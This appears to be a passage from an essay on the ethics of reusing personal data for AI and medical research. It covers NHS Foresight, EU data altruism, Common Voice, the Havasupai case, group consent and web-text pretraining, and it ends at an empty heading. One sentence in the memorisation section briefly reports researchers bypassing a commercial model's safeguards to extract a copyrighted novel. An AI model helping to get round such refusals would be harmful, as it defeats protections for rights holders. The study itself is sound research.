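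AI weakens two premises of the 2016 argument. The benefit is further away, because a model that predicts illness helps nobody until doctors use it to treat people differently. The risk is also different, because records that a model has memorised could leak from it, and an estimate based on stolen computers doesn't include that risk.

In the United States, developers often avoid the need for consent by removing details that identify patients. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes models pretrained on records from a company database covering about 75 million patients. The study needed no consent because an expert had certified that the data met the de-identification standard in US health privacy law. The expert last renewed that certificate in December 2020, and identifying people from supposedly anonymous data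 has probably become easier since.

The most ambitious English project was Foresight, an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history much as a chatbot predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at two London universities trained it on over 10 billion events, such as diagnoses and vaccinations, from the records of about 57 million people between 2018 and 2023. Names and other identifying details had been removed, and the data and the model stayed inside a secure NHS system. Amazon and Databricks provided computing power without seeing either. The British Heart Foundation said that using the entire population would allow unbiased predictions for every group, including people with rare conditions, which is the argument from consent bias.

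The project's GP records came from a collection the NHS had set up for Covid-19 research, and King's College London, one of the universities, said the model was restricted to such research. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England in spring 2025 to question whether the project was lawful, and NHS England paused it. medConfidential (2025), which campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records, complained to the data protection regulator.

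medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the pause was still in force after the researchers released a paper about the model in August 2026. It adds that a government direction in 2026 ended the restriction of the GP collection to Covid research. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the paper contains no results from the model because, before the pause, the team hadn't asked for any to be checked for release. The group's account is hostile to the project, but if it is right, nobody outside the project can yet tell how much good the model would do.

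Nobody has shown that Foresight harmed a patient, so on a purely harm-based view little is wrong with it except a possible loss of trust. On a consent-based view the whole project is wrong, since nobody asked the 57 million people whose records it used. The GPs more narrowly questioned whether the project fell within the stated emergency for which the NHS had collected the records. When people have no chance to refuse, the stated purpose is their main protection, so going beyond it wrongs them even if the new use is as safe as the old one.

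The project also shows how little the national opt-out can cover. If Foresight included everyone in England, it included people who had opted out, nearly three million by the 5% figure. The rules allow this when the data no longer identify anyone. By contrast, researchers in Devon and Cornwall removed everyone on the opt-out list before they stripped out the identifying details. They plan to train AI models to predict strokes from the records of 118,736 patients.

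Heseltine-Carp, Thurtson and colleagues (2025), in *Opinions of the UK general public and stroke survivors*, asked people what they thought of this stroke project. In an online survey, 60 of 61 said it was an appropriate use of NHS data. All 14 people whom doctors interviewed in hospital, and everyone in two focus groups, thought patients had enough opportunity to opt out. This support is strong, but it comes from fewer than a hundred people, most of whom had experience of stroke. The patients who most distrust such a study are also unlikely to volunteer for it. The researchers asked whether the chance to opt out was sufficient, which is an easier question than whether the project should have asked patients for consent.

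Several participants attached conditions. Two people in the focus groups and one in the interviews didn't want insurers, technology firms or drug companies to have the data. Two suggested a register that would let people who had opted out nationally join particular projects, which would restore some of the choice that a single national opt-out removes. Others pointed out that healthy people who had been to hospital only once might never hear about the study, so the researchers put up posters in supermarkets, GP surgeries and post offices.

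## Data altruism: giving data for the common good

Data altruism lets people offer data about themselves for the common good, unlike the system in England that lets patients opt out of having their records used in research. The EU's *Data Governance Act* (2022) defines it as the voluntary sharing of data for objectives of general interest, based on consent, by people who neither seek nor receive a reward beyond compensation for their costs. Companies can also take part by permitting others to use data that describe no individual, such as readings from weather sensors.

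The Act's examples of general interest include healthcare, climate change, transport, official statistics, public services and scientific research, and national law can define these objectives further. A commuter might give a year of her phone's location history to a project that plans bus routes. The project may refund the €5 she spent on mobile data to upload it. If it paid her €100 for the file, she would be selling it, as the writer sold her archive for $2,000.

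This definition draws on both justifications by requiring a person's consent and a purpose in the general interest. A man who lets an advertising firm study his movements may have validly consented, but he isn't practising data altruism, because the firm's purpose is private. A city that copied everyone's location history without permission to improve its buses wouldn't qualify either, even though its purpose is public. But the definition doesn't stop someone from agreeing to a risky use for a slightly useful purpose, so ordinary data protection law has to limit the risk.

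### What a recognised organisation must do

Anybody may collect data given for the common good, but an organisation must register with an authority in a member state to call itself a "data altruism organisation recognised in the Union". To register under the Act, it must be a non-profit that pursues objectives of general interest, be legally independent of any for-profit business, and keep its altruism work separate from its other activities. Registration in one member state is valid throughout the EU.

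Before using donors' data, the organisation must tell them clearly what objectives and purposes the data will serve. It must give them an easy way to withdraw, and it may not use their data for anything they haven't allowed or recruit donors with misleading marketing. It must record who processed the data, when, for what declared purpose and for what fee. Each year it must send the authority a report listing those users, the results and the money it earned.

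Independent review is the weak point, as it was at UK Biobank. The Act's preamble recommends ethics boards with civil society members, but the binding articles don't require a board. The authority supervises the organisation, but no outsider has to approve a particular use of the data. An organisation that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the breach loses the label and its place on the register, but it can keep collecting data if it obeys data protection law.

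### Giving blood

Blood donation is probably the closest familiar practice to data altruism. In much of Europe, donors give about half a litre without payment, and the blood service decides which patients receive it. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood makes the supply more dangerous, because people who need the money have a reason to hide their illnesses. Similarly, if a project paid for each voice recording, some people might rush through hundreds of them carelessly.

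Unlike donated blood, which is used up in a transfusion and which the donor's body replaces within weeks, a location history can serve many projects for years, and it shows where the donor sleeps. A blood donor also has a fair idea of what will happen to her gift, whereas data given for "improving public services" could be used to time traffic lights or to look for benefit fraud. The data donor has one advantage, since she can stop later uses of her data, while a blood donor can't ask for her blood back.

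Under the duty of easy rescue, patients would be obliged to share their records for a safe and valuable study. A patient who did so would deserve about as much praise as someone who repays a loan, and a patient who refused would be doing something wrong. Data altruism instead treats sharing as a gift that patients may withhold without doing wrong.

A duty to share data is compatible with data altruism, since a patient may owe her data and still have the right to decide whether to hand them over. The difference matters when too few people give. Supporters of the duty can then argue for using the records anyway, while supporters of altruism must accept a smaller collection or find a better way to ask for data.

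### One registration

Few organisations have registered for the EU's data altruism label. The European Commission's register, *Registre de l’UE des organisations altruistes en matière de données reconnues*, listed one in March 2025, a Barcelona association called Datalog. There was still only one in May 2025, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). The Commission dropped its planned rulebook, which would have set detailed requirements for security and for what donors must be told before they agree.

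In July 2026, the Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), described Datalog as one of the "pioneering associations" on the register but gave no total, so others may have joined since the last firm count. Datalog collects data about cities for work on problems such as energy poverty and transport. People can donate data through a service called MiDATALOG, and researchers can analyse the real data inside a protected system but cannot take them out.

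The number of registered organisations is a better measure of demand for the label than of people's willingness to give data. UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers without such a label. Registered organisations must submit reports and accept supervision, and in return they get a logo and the right to use a title. MediaLaws' *The Data Omnibus* describes research that attributes these organisations' difficulties to a lack of support from member states and the Commission.

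The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would repeal the Data Governance Act and move its provisions on data altruism into the Data Act. It would also change the rules on training AI with personal data. A June 2026 draft of the position of member states' governments, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would abolish the rulebook, a planned standard consent form and the provision for national policies on data altruism, and would replace the national registers with a single EU one. The draft treats the national policies as an obligation, although the Data Governance Act says member states "may" have them.

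EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Omnibus offers "a lighter trust architecture" for data altruism. Losing the rulebook probably matters little in practice, since the Commission had already abandoned it. Losing the consent form matters more, because it would have given donors the same wording in every country and made withdrawing simpler. MediaLaws complains that the proposal does not address the lack of support. The June draft would partly address this by letting governments fund data altruism organisations, but it wouldn't require them to.

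AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that Germany and seven other states asked for more time and that the June vote did not take place. The governments agreed on a position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the details may have changed between June and October. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position. In December the Parliament's work was on hold because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. The 2022 rules therefore still apply.

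### Can a commercial AI model serve the general interest?

The Act doesn't exclude AI companies. Its preamble lists machine learning among the uses that pools of donated data should make possible. Users of the data may have commercial purposes and may pay the organisation for access. But the Act requires an objective, and machine learning is a method, so it doesn't meet that requirement by itself.

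Suppose a company trains a model on donated brain scans to detect strokes and sells it to hospitals. Healthcare is on the Act's list, and patients still benefit when the company makes a profit, as they do when a hospital buys drugs. Suppose instead that the company wants donated letters and diaries to train a general chatbot. Some customers will use the chatbot to understand a diagnosis and others to write advertisements. If being useful to many people were enough to put the chatbot in the general interest, a supermarket would qualify too, and the restriction on purposes would exclude very little.

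A better test is whether the organisation that holds the data can name a public objective and hold the company to it. For the stroke model, a contract could do this by allowing the company to use the scans only for that model. A contract can't do this for the chatbot, because the same parameters produce both the medical answers and the advertisements, and nobody can limit a donated diary's influence to the medical answers. So a model built for a defined public purpose can probably qualify even if a company sells it, and a general-purpose model probably can't. Releasing the general-purpose model for free would spread its benefits more widely, but the company would have even less control over how people used it.

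### Common Voice

Common Voice is the best-known collection of donated training data. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, started it in 2017 to collect speech that anyone could use to train speech recognition. Volunteers read short sentences aloud on a website, and other volunteers check that the recordings match the text. By 2024 the collection held more than 30,000 hours of speech in over 120 languages.

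Mozilla releases the recordings under a public domain dedication called CC0. Anyone may copy them, sell them or train a commercial model on them, without asking or paying. People who download the collection agree not to try to identify the speakers, but may otherwise use the recordings for any purpose. As in data altruism, Common Voice contributors consent and give their data unpaid, but use of the data is not restricted to the general interest. The Act does not regulate sharing under open licences, so Mozilla may do this. An organisation with the EU label would struggle to offer recordings on these terms, because it must keep their use within the objectives donors accepted.

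In some ways the volunteers' consent is much better than a blogger's. They made the recordings to train machines, so training a speech recogniser isn't a secondary use. Somebody else wrote the sentences they read aloud, so the recordings reveal little beyond the sound of their voices and any details they choose to give, such as age and accent.

The permission is as wide as blanket consent, though. A developer could use the same recordings to build software that imitates human speech, or a system that listens in on phone calls. A volunteer who wanted computers to understand Welsh might be dismayed by either, and she can't recall copies already downloaded. Such wide terms are easier to defend for a few minutes of reading aloud than for a medical file or a diary, where an unexpected use could do the donor far more damage.

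### Too few donors, and the wrong ones

Critics can point out that donations rarely add up to as much data as AI developers want. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, more than twenty times what Common Voice had collected by 2024. Collecting enough text would be harder still. The writer with ten years of posts could donate about 130,000 tokens, so a developer would need nearly eight million donors like her to reach one trillion. Donations could hardly supply enough data to pretrain a large model, but they could supply enough for fine-tuning, which needs far less. They may also be the only source of data for languages in which companies see little profit.

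People who donate data also differ from people who don't, which is another case of consent bias. Common Voice's 2024 recordings included well over 1,000 hours of Esperanto, an invented language with at most a couple of million speakers, but fewer than 50 hours of Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak. Esperanto has enthusiastic volunteers, so a developer who relied on the collection would serve Esperanto speakers better than Hindi speakers.

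Statistical correction can help up to a point. Suppose a city of 100,000 people, 20,000 of them over 70, plans its buses from donated location histories. If 1% of the over-70s and 6% of everyone else donate, the city gets 200 older donors and 4,800 younger ones, so older people make up 4% of the donors instead of 20%. The planners can correct for this by counting each older donor's journeys six times as heavily as a younger donor's. This works if the 200 travel like other people their age, but they are probably more comfortable with smartphones, and they may be fitter too. Recruiting older donors at day centres would help more than any reweighting.

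### Private profit from a gift

Some people find it unfair that companies profit from data that volunteers give for free. A partial reply is that companies already sell medicines made from unpaid donors' plasma, and few donors seem to think this spoils the gift, since patients need the medicines and somebody has to make them. A company that builds a useful product from donated recordings has also done work of its own.

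The reply depends on donors knowing what kinds of company may use their data, as UK Biobank's dispute over insurers showed. Under the Act, an organisation must tell donors the purposes before it uses their data, but it sends the list of users and fees to the authority in its annual report. Data protection law separately requires it to tell people who will receive their data, but it can name a category such as "technology companies", which covers many firms. Publishing the full list of users would take little extra work.

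Profit also raises the question of who should get the money. Suppose 10,000 volunteers donate recordings and a company pays the organisation €200,000 for access. Giving each volunteer €20 would be a reward, so their donations would no longer count as data altruism. The organisation could instead spend the fee on recording languages that lack volunteers, which would respect the reason people gave. Common Voice can't require such a fee under CC0. The usual argument for its terms is that free recordings help smaller companies most, because the largest already have plenty of speech data. That is plausible, but the largest companies can use the recordings too, without having to share what they build.

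## People affected by data they did not give

Someone who gives her data to a public project decides only for herself, but the data may also reveal things about people nobody asked. For example, if a DNA test shows that a woman carries the variant that causes Huntington's disease, her identical twin carries it too, and each of her other siblings has about a one in two chance of carrying it. Photographs raise a similar problem. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Clicks to Consensus* that users often upload pictures of people they haven't tagged. Some of these people have no account, so the site has no easy way to ask them.

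People can reveal private facts about their friends by sharing facts about themselves. In *You are who you know*, Mislove, Viswanath and colleagues studied two online social networks where people with something in common were more likely to be friends. Once the researchers knew certain attributes of 20% of the users, they could infer those attributes for others with high accuracy. A user who left her profile blank may have protected very little, because her friends had filled in theirs.

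### The tyranny of the minority

Companies can also infer things about people from data that strangers gave. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how the US retailer Target predicted which customers were pregnant. Analysts worked out how the shopping of the few women on its baby shower registry differed from other people's, then searched the remaining customers' records for the same pattern. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority", because a few people's willingness to disclose something exposes everyone who resembles them.

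In an invented example, a shop has 100,000 customers who have told it nothing, and it knows from birth statistics that about 2,000 of them are pregnant. Another 200 women have joined its baby registry, and 60% of them bought a certain lotion and certain vitamins in the same month. So did 2,180 of the 100,000. If pregnant women outside the registry shop like those on it, 1,200 of these 2,180 are pregnant (60% of 2,000). The shop can therefore estimate that each of the 2,180 has a 55% chance of being pregnant, compared with 2% for a customer picked at random.

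Staying off the registry protected none of the 2,180 women. If half of the 200 women on it had stayed off too, the margin of error on the 60% would have grown from about 7 percentage points to about 10, and the shop's guesses would have been nearly as good. As with the ten columnists' archives, the result did not depend on any one woman's data.

The calculation depends on the registered women being typical. Barocas and Nissenbaum observe that refusing consent protects people less when those who agree are more representative. Medical researchers want volunteers who resemble everyone else, to avoid consent bias, but the better they succeed, the more accurately a model can describe the people who said no. Barocas and Nissenbaum add in a longer chapter, *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, that companies also have little reason to persuade more people to consent than they need.

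A customer could still object to the shop using her own purchases, which it needs to apply the pattern to her. But few people think of buying lotion as private. Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they point out that a review board has to judge a medical study's risks reasonable before patients are asked to sign, while online a person's agreement has often been the only check. They argue that when refusing makes no difference to how a company treats someone, the treatment itself has to be defensible.

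### The Havasupai's blood

The best-known dispute over reused samples involved the Havasupai, an easily identified tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), the Arizona Court of Appeals set out the history in the light most favourable to the tribe, as the law required at that stage.

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, who also wanted to study schizophrenia. He told her that the tribe probably wouldn't be interested, though he didn't rule it out. Almost immediately, she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among the Havasupai, and she received it.

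Researchers took blood from more than 200 people between 1990 and 1992, according to the court, though other accounts range from 100 to 400. In November 1991 Markow reported that the members' genes varied too little to show that diabetes among them was genetic. Researchers at her university and elsewhere kept using the blood, which contributed to at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers. Some of this work was on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia to North America, though the Havasupai believe that their people originated in the Grand Canyon.

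In March 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended the defence of a dissertation based on the samples. She asked the student how he had obtained the donors' permission and got no clear answer. That May the tribe banished the university's professors and employees from its reservation, and in 2004 the tribe and 52 of its members sued. A trial judge dismissed the cases because the plaintiffs' letters hadn't explained the sums they demanded. The appeal court revived them without deciding whether anybody had consented. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that on 20 April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each if shared equally. *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* (Couzin-Frankel, 2010) reports that it also agreed to return more than 100 DNA samples. Markow denied any wrongdoing and said she had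 been doing good science.

The consent-based complaint is that the researchers went beyond what the donors had agreed to, though how far beyond is less clear than most accounts suggest. The donors signed a form allowing research to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". In Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, Kelly Lowenberg says that this wording would permit the later studies, but that a signed form is only evidence of an agreement, and the donors believed they were giving blood for diabetes research. According to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*, the tribal council had authorised research on diabetes. The form does seem to cover the schizophrenia study, although that study went beyond what donors say they understood. It perhaps also covers the study of inbreeding, which can cause illness, but it is hard to see how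 it covers the study of ancient migration.

Only people who gave blood can make this complaint, but stigma can affect the whole tribe, including people who refused to give any. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the Havasupai attached a heavy stigma to mental illness, and members said they would have refused to take part in research on it. Removing the donors' names wouldn't have solved this problem because, as *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* explains, samples without names can still harm a group if researchers know which group they came from. The dispute also had practical effects. In 2003 the members' lawyers wrote that many of their clients were now afraid to visit the health clinic or to give blood for their own treatment.

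The migration research also harmed the tribe by contradicting its belief that it originated in the Grand Canyon. According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, the Havasupai's sovereignty and their claim to be the canyon's guardians rest on that origin, so the harm extended to members who had given no blood. This harm doesn't by itself show that the researchers did wrong. Scientists don't usually wrong people by contradicting their beliefs, and another dissertation probably changed few outsiders' minds, since most scientists already believed that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia. But donors had more to complain about than readers of an unwelcome archaeology book, because the evidence came from blood they had given for another purpose.

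Members of Picuris Pueblo, a Native American community in New Mexico, decided to study their population's history with DNA. According to *Picuris Pueblo oral history and genomics reveal continuity in US Southwest* (2025), two years of consultation followed. The tribal council reviewed and approved the study, and a tribal liaison explained the consent form to participants in English and Northern Tiwa. They chose to take the risk that the results would not support their oral history.

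### Limiting what a model may be used for

A model can also harm people whose data it was not trained on, even when the training data identify no person or group. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical case in which psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings and anonymised records to a university hospital. The hospital trains a model that predicts depression from a person's voice and sells it to an insurer, which uses it on applicants who phone its hotline. No patient's record has leaked, but the applicants may pay more for insurance or be refused it.

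European data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, so in their view it doesn't stop the sale. It does apply when the insurer assesses a particular applicant, but she may have to agree or go without insurance. In *AI models*, a heise online interview about their work, they say employers already want models of this sort.

They propose a purpose limit on the model itself, so that people could train it, use it or pass it on only for the purposes for which the training data were collected. Anyone who trained a new model on an existing dataset would have to prove what those purposes were and keep to them. Developers of models that others could easily misuse would also have to register with a public authority.

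They argue that patients trusted the hospital to use their recordings for medicine. They also argue that whoever holds the model has the power to estimate the mental health of anyone whose voice they can record, so the law should intervene before they use it. Applicants also lose privacy when a model predicts a private fact about them, even though nobody stole or leaked it. Ruschemeier adds in the interview that consent is the wrong instrument, because a patient who shares her data is unknowingly deciding for the whole community.

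A purpose limit would protect the patients well, since it keeps the hospital to what they agreed to, but it would protect the applicants less reliably. An insurer could pay 5,000 people to record their voices and tell them it would use the recordings to assess applicants. Everyone in the dataset would have agreed and the purpose would never have changed, but the applicants would be no better off. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also think the law should forbid some purposes outright, as the European Health Data Space does for insurance. The reason for that ban is the harm to applicants, so it protects them whatever the people in the dataset agreed to.

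The limit also depends on how broadly the hospital words the purpose. If it collected the recordings for "medical care", it could reuse the model to look for early signs of dementia. If it collected them "to predict depression", it couldn't, even if patients would have welcomed it. Biobanks also have to choose how broadly to word the purpose when they write a broad consent form.

### A right not to be profiled

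Ploug proposes a right against AI profiling from public data. The right would belong to the person the software assesses, who could waive it. It would cover profiling for any purpose, though other rights could outweigh it. He fears that profiling exposes people to social control and stigma, and that some will come to see themselves as ill because a program classed them that way.

Orrù doubts that people could find out who is profiling them, and adds that a company analysing old posts can't tell which of the writers agreed. She also points out that one person's waiver can expose others, such as relatives with a similar disposition to disease. Ploug admits this but doesn't explain how consent would deal with it. Finally, Orrù objects that the right covers only one technique, so lawmakers would have to keep adding new rights as technology changed. She would rather have institutions regulate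 how data move than rely on individuals to enforce their rights.

If profiling is forbidden by default, it matters less that companies are hard to trace, because a regulator could demand proof of consent and individuals wouldn't need to trace anything. The objection about relatives is harder to answer. If a man lets an app analyse his posts for signs of bipolar disorder, he hasn't waived his mother's right, and the company would still need her permission to profile her from her own posts. But anyone who learns his result can infer that she is more likely to have the disorder too. Ploug's right can forbid a company to act on that inference, but it can't prevent people from making it.

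### Asking the group

Since individual consent leaves so many people out, some writers would ask the group for consent. US tribes already have some power to insist on this. Bioethicists at NIH, the US medical research agency, explain that the revised federal research rules allow for extra protections that a tribe's official governing body has passed into law. People in the wider movement for Indigenous data governance argue that Indigenous peoples should decide how others collect and use data about them. The movement's best-known statement is the CARE principles of 2019, which include collective benefit and Indigenous authority over the data.

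*Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a review of 38 guidelines, found that some were vague about reusing data. These suggested broad consent for "future research", which leaves researchers to decide what the phrase means. Guidelines also mentioned protecting a community from harm without specifying how.

Most people affected by a model have no tribal council, so Kyi and colleagues propose consent assemblies, modelled on the citizens' assemblies that have discussed abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. Organisers would invite perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 people and choose 30 to 200 of the volunteers by lottery, so that the panel resembled the population. Members would question companies and independent experts, deliberate, and then accept the proposed use of data, with or without conditions, or reject it.

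One of Kyi and colleagues' two fictional examples concerns generative AI. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for images that users have uploaded. The users once agreed to let the platforms share data with third parties, but the platforms worry about legal trouble and ask for an assembly. The data protection authority invites people who have uploaded photos and people who haven't, because the second group may appear in the pictures too. It also holds a separate assembly of women and racialised people, whom AI systems have often treated badly. The general assembly refuses, mainly because the old consent couldn't cover a technology that users didn't know about. Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome, so it isn't evidence of what a real assembly would decide.

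Kyi and colleagues suggest acting only on decisions that at least 75% of an assembly's members support. A vote of 60 to 40 would then not settle the matter, and somebody would have to choose a default. If an assembly exactly mirrored a platform's ten million users, even a 75% vote would approve using the pictures of 2.5 million people who would have refused. Kyi and colleagues accept that individual autonomy would suffer, and they would let people opt out. They also acknowledge that assemblies take time and that companies may try to manipulate them.

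It is doubtful that an assembly's decision is consent. It has been compared with the decisions of elected representatives and trade unions, but workers join a union and citizens can vote, whereas a lottery picks the assembly's members. A well-run assembly shows what people like you would probably decide after hearing both sides and thinking for several days. That is hypothetical consent, and the assembly is much better evidence of it than a company's guess. Its decision would give a regulator a good reason to set a rule, but it doesn't mean that you agreed.

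### Who speaks for a group, and what a dissenter is owed

Although the Havasupai had a recognised council, it was unclear who could claim on whose behalf. The tribe asked for $50 million for itself and the members it represented, while 52 members hired their own lawyers. A federal court dismissed the tribe's claim to sue on its members' behalf, and the settlement money went to individuals. People with depression are in a weaker position because they have no elected body, and a charity that speaks for them may have only a small fraction of them as members.

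Kyi and colleagues suggest that a family might decide together about DNA. That could work for a couple and their adult children, but giving every relative a veto would be unworkable. If a donor needed 12 relatives to agree, and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing, only 28% of donors could go ahead. A woman with an inherited cancer can reasonably take part in a study without her cousins' permission. She might owe them a warning, and the researchers certainly owe them secure storage of the data.

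A person may refuse to take part in a study that her group has approved. The procedure at Picuris Pueblo handled this well, because it required each participant's consent as well as the council's approval. Someone who refuses can keep her own saliva out of the study, but she can't stop the study from describing her ancestors.

Someone may also want to join research that her group has forbidden. The Navajo Nation adopted a moratorium on genetic research before the Havasupai learned about the misuse of their blood. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, states that its findings don't represent the whole tribe's views. A member of a nation with such a ban who has a rare inherited disease may badly want scientists to study it, while her neighbours may fear what a paper about her genes would imply about theirs. The council owes her reasons, a chance to argue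 her case and a date on which it will reconsider the ban. Researchers could sometimes satisfy both sides by publishing without naming the tribe, but that would be difficult for a group like the Havasupai, with 650 people in one canyon.

### How far each justification extends

The harm-based justification extends to groups fairly easily, because it does not depend on who supplied the data. An insurance applicant whom a model rates poorly counts as much as a patient whose voice recordings trained it. Anyone relying on this justification has to include harms such as stigma, which fall on a whole group, and judge the practice as a whole. It deals badly with the Havasupai's objection to having their blood used to contradict their own history. They would still have that objection if nobody outside the canyon had read the dissertation.

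Consent can justify research on a group when the research is specifically about that group and its members accept the authority of a body that consents for them. Consent can't cover everyone a model might describe, because nobody can identify them in advance and giving each of them a veto would stop almost all research, including research they would want. The donors' permission still matters, but it shows only that the donors weren't wronged. People who gave no data need limits on what anyone may do with the model, and an elected parliament can set those limits without claiming that they consented.

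## Pretraining on text collected from the web

The writer with ten years of posts, reviews and stories online has published about 130,000 tokens. Meta said in 2024 that it had pretrained its Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens. Her words would make up about one part in 115 million of a 15-trillion-token collection, roughly the same proportion as three seconds in ten years.

Her effect on the model would be about as small. Suppose the developer adjusts the parameters once for every 16 million tokens, or about 940,000 times. All her posts together would supply less than 1% of the text for a single adjustment. The model could also memorise little of what she wrote. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues estimated, a model with 100 billion parameters could memorise 45 gigabytes. If that capacity were divided equally among all the tokens in the collection, her posts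 would get about 390 bytes, enough for three or four sentences.

If the developer removed a blogger's posts and trained the model again, nobody could tell the difference, so the harm-based justification looks strong. She is no worse off than if the developer had skipped her blog, and the model is useful to a great many people. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about a tenth of the world's adults had used ChatGPT by 2025.

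A developer that collects everyone's posts can't justify doing so by arguing that using any one blog does little harm. The collection as a whole can harm people whose personal details the model memorises, as well as entire professions.

### What a model remembers

Models memorize some texts more fully than others. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may refuse more reliably, but a refusal only keeps the text from users and does not remove it from the model.

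A famous novel is an extreme case because the web is full of copies and quotations of it. Most blog posts appear only once, which makes the writer's posts much safer, but not completely safe. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to produce people's names, phone numbers and email addresses, some of which appeared in only one training document.

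Suppose a woman put her address on her blog in 2009 to advertise a garage sale, and she still lives there when she leaves a violent husband. Deleting the post won't remove her address from a model that has memorised it. Her husband, who would once have had to find the old page, may now only have to ask a chatbot. If this happened to one author in a million, a collection with 115 million authors would expose 115 of them.

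Developers can reduce this harm by removing phone numbers and home addresses and deleting repeated passages before training, then testing what the finished model reveals. These steps cost little compared with training. A developer that skips them can't claim that it did as little harm as it reasonably could, so the harm-based justification doesn't cover it.

### Losses that no single author causes

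The writer may also lose commissions if her editors switch to a cheaper AI product. Hardly any of that loss would come from the use of her own posts, because the company built the product almost entirely from other people's writing. If 10,000 columnists with archives like hers refused to let developers use their work, they would withdraw 1.3 billion tokens, or about 0.009% of the collection. The model would probably write somewhat worse columns, but it would still have learned English, argument and most of the news from everyone else.

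Columnists' writing contributes something to AI models, since AI companies pay some newspapers for the right to use their articles and would hardly do so if good writing made no difference. Even so, if every columnist refused to let their work be used for training, that might not save many of their jobs, so consent offers little protection against this harm.

Anyone who justifies reusing people's data on harm-based grounds has to weigh these losses against what everybody else gains. Societies usually accept that a new technology will put some people out of work, as they accept that a better shop will take customers from its neighbour. They can also limit how much any one person loses, for example by paying for job retraining. That would help a columnist more than removing her posts from the training data would, and it would help a colleague who never posted anything online just as much.

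### Asking millions of people

On the consent-based view, the developer needed permission from everyone whose posts it used, if they have a right over that use. Many of them are impossible to find because they wrote under nicknames, on forums that closed years ago, or with email addresses they no longer check. Some have died. It is also often unclear whom to ask, because a newspaper may own a column and dozens of people may have edited an encyclopedia entry.

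Permission from every author would still leave out people they wrote about. If a blogger writes about her sister's divorce, she can consent to the use of her own writing, but not on her sister's behalf. News reports, court records and restaurant reviews also describe many people who didn't write them.

Some developers have tried to use only text that comes with some kind of permission. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), by Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, collected eight terabytes of text that was either out of copyright or openly licensed. Two seven-billion-parameter models trained on it performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The Llama models date from 2023, so this doesn't show that a developer could build a leading model this way. Open licences are also imperfect evidence of consent, since many authors chose them before anyone trained chatbots. But those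 authors did at least invite strangers to copy and reuse their work, which most bloggers didn't do.

### When asking is impracticable

Asking everyone for consent would be impossible for much of the web, as developers often say, but that doesn't by itself justify using their data. If you find a bicycle and can't trace its owner, you aren't free to ride it to work. You may ride it to fetch a doctor, but the emergency justifies that, and the difficulty of finding the owner only explains why you didn't ask.

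Research ethics treats impracticability in much the same way, since it is only one of several conditions for a consent waiver. AI developers meet those conditions unevenly:

- **Practicability.** Nobody can ask the members of a dead forum. A social network can ask all its users the next time they log in, so the excuse doesn't apply to companies that train on their own users' posts.
- **Minimal risk.** The risk to most authors is tiny, but it isn't tiny for a woman in hiding, and the developer doesn't know who she is.
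- **Identifiable data.** A chatbot needs to know who the president is. It doesn't need a private person's phone number, so a developer should remove such details where it can find them.
- **Information afterwards.** A developer can't write to people it can't identify, but it could publish a searchable list of the sites it copied. A general statement that the data include public web pages doesn't tell a blogger whether hers was among them.

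Developers are furthest from meeting the requirement that someone else decide whether consent can be waived. A hospital researcher who wants a waiver has to persuade a board that may refuse, whereas an AI company usually decides for itself that asking for consent is too difficult, and it profits from that decision. A regulator could take the board's place, as regulators in Europe partly do.

### The norms of the open web

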